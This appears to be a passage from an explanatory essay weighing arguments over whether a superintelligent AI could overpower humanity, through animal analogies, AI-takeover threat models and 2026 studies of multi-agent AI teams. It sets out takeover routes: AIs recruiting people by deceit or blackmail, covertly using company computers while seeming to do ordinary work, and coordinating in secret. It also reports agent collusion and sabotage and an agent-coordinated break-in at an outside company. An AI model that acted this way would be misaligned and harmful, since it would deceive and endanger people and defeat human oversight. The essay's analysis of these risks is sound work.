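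The animals that hold out best against people tend to be small and quick to breed. Australia released myxomatosis to control its rabbits in 1950. The disease killed most of them, but the survivors bred, and within years their descendants were more resistant. The rabbits adapted with little or no intelligence, which makes them an exception to Gray's pairing of "intelligent" with "adaptive". Humans could not do the same because they take twenty years or more to produce a generation. Large, slow-breeding animals have generally done badly against people. Humans are also large and slow to breed, although they have numbers and tools that no moa had.

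Even a careful list would have humans as the cleverer side in every entry, and more research couldn't change that. The list would therefore measure how people limited by budgets, scruples and short attention spans treat other animals, and a superintelligence might have none of these limits.

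## How much power does greater intelligence bring?

Even a superintelligence with no scruples and endless patience would need some way to turn its intelligence into power. Among people, greater intelligence brings little extra power. Katja Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and a new AI might start with none of them.

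A superintelligence would be much further above the average person than any member of Mensa is, so these figures can't show that it would be weak. But they are a reason not to equate intelligence with power.

### Acting without a body

Cegłowski used his two cat examples to argue that a mind on a server would have little influence over people, and that a body might not help it much. MIRI replies to the Hawking example that an internet connection is enough to influence people. Software with a connection can trade shares, open an email account, telephone people, rent computers, copy itself onto them and hire staff. Gray writes that if it needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Hawking could have done the same, and he fails in Cegłowski's example only because Cegłowski leaves out any helpers.

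Gray suggests that Einstein could teach his cat to walk into a carrier by patiently rewarding it in small steps. More importantly, people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning, so a stranger who can only send them text can still persuade, pay or blackmail them. Cegłowski doubted that a vastly smarter being could think like a person, but today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while Einstein had no comparable record of how cats think.

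The ability to follow an argument also protects people. Unlike emus, they can publish a warning, freeze a bank account, pass a law or switch off a data centre. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepts that the off switch would make a takeover harder but takes little comfort from it. AIs could recruit people through deceit, threats or sincere promises of better treatment afterwards, and the recruits could rent buildings and servers in their own names. AIs might also use a company's own machines for their plans while appearing to do ordinary work. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

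A plan like this is weak because every recruit might inform on it. But people who received the warning would still have to agree to switch off something that many of them relied on or made money from. The Emu War had no equivalent problem, because the emus did not benefit from the machine guns.

Wars between human groups are a better comparison, since both sides can talk and change allegiance. MIRI points out that in such wars even a small technological lead has sometimes been decisive. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, most of the fighters on his side were local people who had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. Steel, horses and a smallpox epidemic also helped the Spaniards, so greater intelligence is not a good explanation for their victory.

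### Knowledge that no single mind holds

The last of Cegłowski's inside arguments in the Idle Words text is named after *Gilligan's Island*, a 1960s American television comedy about castaways. One of them, the Professor, is brilliant enough to make a radio out of coconuts, but the group can't build a boat. Cegłowski thinks that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make microchips again. In his view, people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds, when it is really spread across a civilisation.

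In the Emu War, Meredith's advantage over the birds came mostly from a gun that he had not invented and could not have made. Grace similarly argues that a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to invent new superweapons by itself.

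MIRI thinks Cegłowski has this backwards, because software is easier to combine than people. Gray imagines an Einstein on every blade (a thin computer in a data-centre rack) rather than one colossal Einstein. Whatever one of them learned, the rest could quickly learn too, and adding more would only mean copying code onto more hardware. To show how fast experience could build up, Gray considers a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years. That makes 100,000 visits, about as many people as Britain's National Health Service deals with in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from one year of the service's data would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years in practice.

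That overstates what a year of records would teach, since much of what a doctor knows never gets written down. Grace makes a similar point about factories, which contain knowledge that even their owners may not be able to explain. Still, Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with each other. If so, they might be even more formidable than a comparison of single minds suggests.

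A new AI would also start in the middle of a civilisation rather than on an island, with most of that civilisation's written knowledge already in its memory. Cegłowski's argument survives only as a point about dependence, because the machine would still need people to make its chips and keep the power on. If it destroyed humanity before it could replace them, it would lose both. How long this protects people depends on how soon robots could run mines, chip factories and power stations without them.

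Physical limits could also slow a machine down. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes Intel as a superhuman intelligence made of people and computers. Intel uses its chips to design better chips, yet its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. He argues elsewhere that most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum possible efficiency, so even a brilliant designer could double that efficiency only once or twice. These are good reasons to doubt sudden, explosive economic growth, but weaker reasons to doubt a takeover, since a machine could gain control of existing power stations without making them more efficient.

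### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky thinks that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trained it could then use the same computers to run a great many copies. He calculates, using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

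If there were 400 million copies of an AI, they would equal more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. People would outnumber them by only about 20 to one, whereas in the Emu War 20,000 birds outnumbered three soldiers by more than 6,000 to one. The ratio of people to AIs could also fall quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

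Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would want to overthrow humanity and would work together to do it, and he leaves the question of why for later. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, because rival companies and governments would own different systems and could use some to watch the others. He replies that a balance of power is no help if the AIs have more in common with each other than with their owners. Grace doubts that the AIs would build up resources so easily, since the money they earned would normally go to those owners.

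Copying also has a drawback for the machines, because identical copies share their weaknesses, whereas some emus were warier than others. If people found a trick that fooled one copy, or a fault that revealed it, it would probably work on millions.

### The chimpanzee comparison

People who fear superintelligence tend to compare humanity with chimpanzees instead of emus. Humans have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans now decide whether chimpanzees have any forest left. They argue that if a fairly modest difference brings that much control, a superintelligence would have at least as much control over us. Humans stand in for the AI in both comparisons, but the chimpanzee comparison concerns control of the planet rather than five weeks of one campaign against emus.

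*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't remake the forest to suit themselves. The post's author knows of no general rule that the smartest animal in an area controls it. Grace similarly points out that elephants have not in any sense won over gnats. The post concludes that something qualitative separates humans from all other animals. A similar divide might separate AI from humans, but the author sees no good reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that it will.

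Culture is the leading candidate for what made humans different. A reader of the post quotes *Better without AI*, in which David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture, and that the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people were born smarter. Chapman dates human power too late, since people had spread to every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed. But he is right that brains alone can't explain the last few centuries, when human power grew enormously and human brains hardly changed.

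Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that humans took two steps from zero to one when they acquired symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Nobody can take those steps again. A machine might have much better physics than ours, but it could not repeat the jump from no physics to some. Humans also understand enough about computing, economics and game theory to reason about minds far more capable than their own, which chimpanzees cannot do. Vinding says none of this justifies complacency.

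We don't know whether there are other steps from zero to one, and a chimpanzee would have struggled to predict writing. Readers of the LessWrong post suggest several candidates. One notes that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an expert AI might be copied in seconds or minutes, and its knowledge need not die with anyone. Another imagines waking for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be lost within a few waking days. The post's author accepts that AIs could be much better than people at accumulating knowledge, but isn't sure how much that would matter compared with being able to accumulate it at all.

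Vinding also uses chess to question how far ahead of humans a machine could get. A beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's best was 2,882, and estimates put a perfect player at around 3,600, so the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. This is a fair reply to the view that the whole range of human ability is tiny, but it gives little reason to expect humans to win a conflict with a more capable machine. Carlsen's best rating is still about 700 points below perfect play, and by Vinding's own figures a player that far behind wins about 1.5 per cent of the time.

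The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that a machine could take power from people just by making slightly better decisions more consistently. Its example is a video game in which every additional 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. The best players are eight such steps above an ordinary player, so their odds of winning are 6,561 to one, which is much more than a slight advantage.

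A slight advantage can be enough to prevail overall if there are many contests. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each independent contest wins most of 101 contests about 84 per cent of the time, and most of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This seems a better model of a slow takeover, through thousands of business deals and political disputes, than of a war. It also assumes that people keep following rules under which they are losing. The post's author calls Cegłowski's talk "reasonable-ish" but thinks none of its arguments affect this case. The emu example does affect it a little, because the emus survived by avoiding the kind of fight that suited the guns.

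Emus and chimpanzees did not create humans, so comparisons with them leave out people's best advantages over AI and some of their worst weaknesses. People build AI systems, can test them before release, and can cut off their electricity. But people also teach these systems much of what they know and put them to work in banks and armies.

### What AI agents could do by late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but mathematicians expected that converting the proof into a form a computer could check line by line would take years. Dozens of Claude agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, finished it in 11 days with occasional directions from one researcher. Their early attempts failed because they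 lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of what still needed proving.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, sharing tasks and notes through a database, and no researcher steered them. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the September proof, and Martin calls it a "toy experiment". Even so, it looks a lot like Gray's rack of Einsteins. With at least ten times as many agents and a head start, the work went about nine times faster, so the gain from copying was large but limited.

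Agents do less well without a clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when they could treat each other as tools, but struggled as long-lived peers with separate goals. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AIs would have to coordinate on something much harder, and in secret. However, the collusion weakens the hope that AIs could police each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at an outside company over several days.

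The best models still fall short of skilled staff at some ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tested them on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would an employee's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65 per cent for the leading models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met the employee standard. The usual benchmarks can make models look better than this because, as Hong and colleagues explain, they often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools, as its staff do.

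These are shortcomings of 2026 models, though, and may not last long. A superintelligence by definition would not have them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, so people may not know how far ahead or behind the models are.

AI agents can already use computers to do long, difficult projects in large teams, and MIRI's claim that software doesn't need a body to get things done looks sound. But defeating people who are on their guard is a different kind of task. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem could check each step by computer and try again whenever they failed, and the theorem didn't change in response. People who noticed a takeover would change their plans and start disconnecting equipment. Nobody has tested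 AI agents against a whole society that was trying to stop them, and a realistic test would be too dangerous to run.
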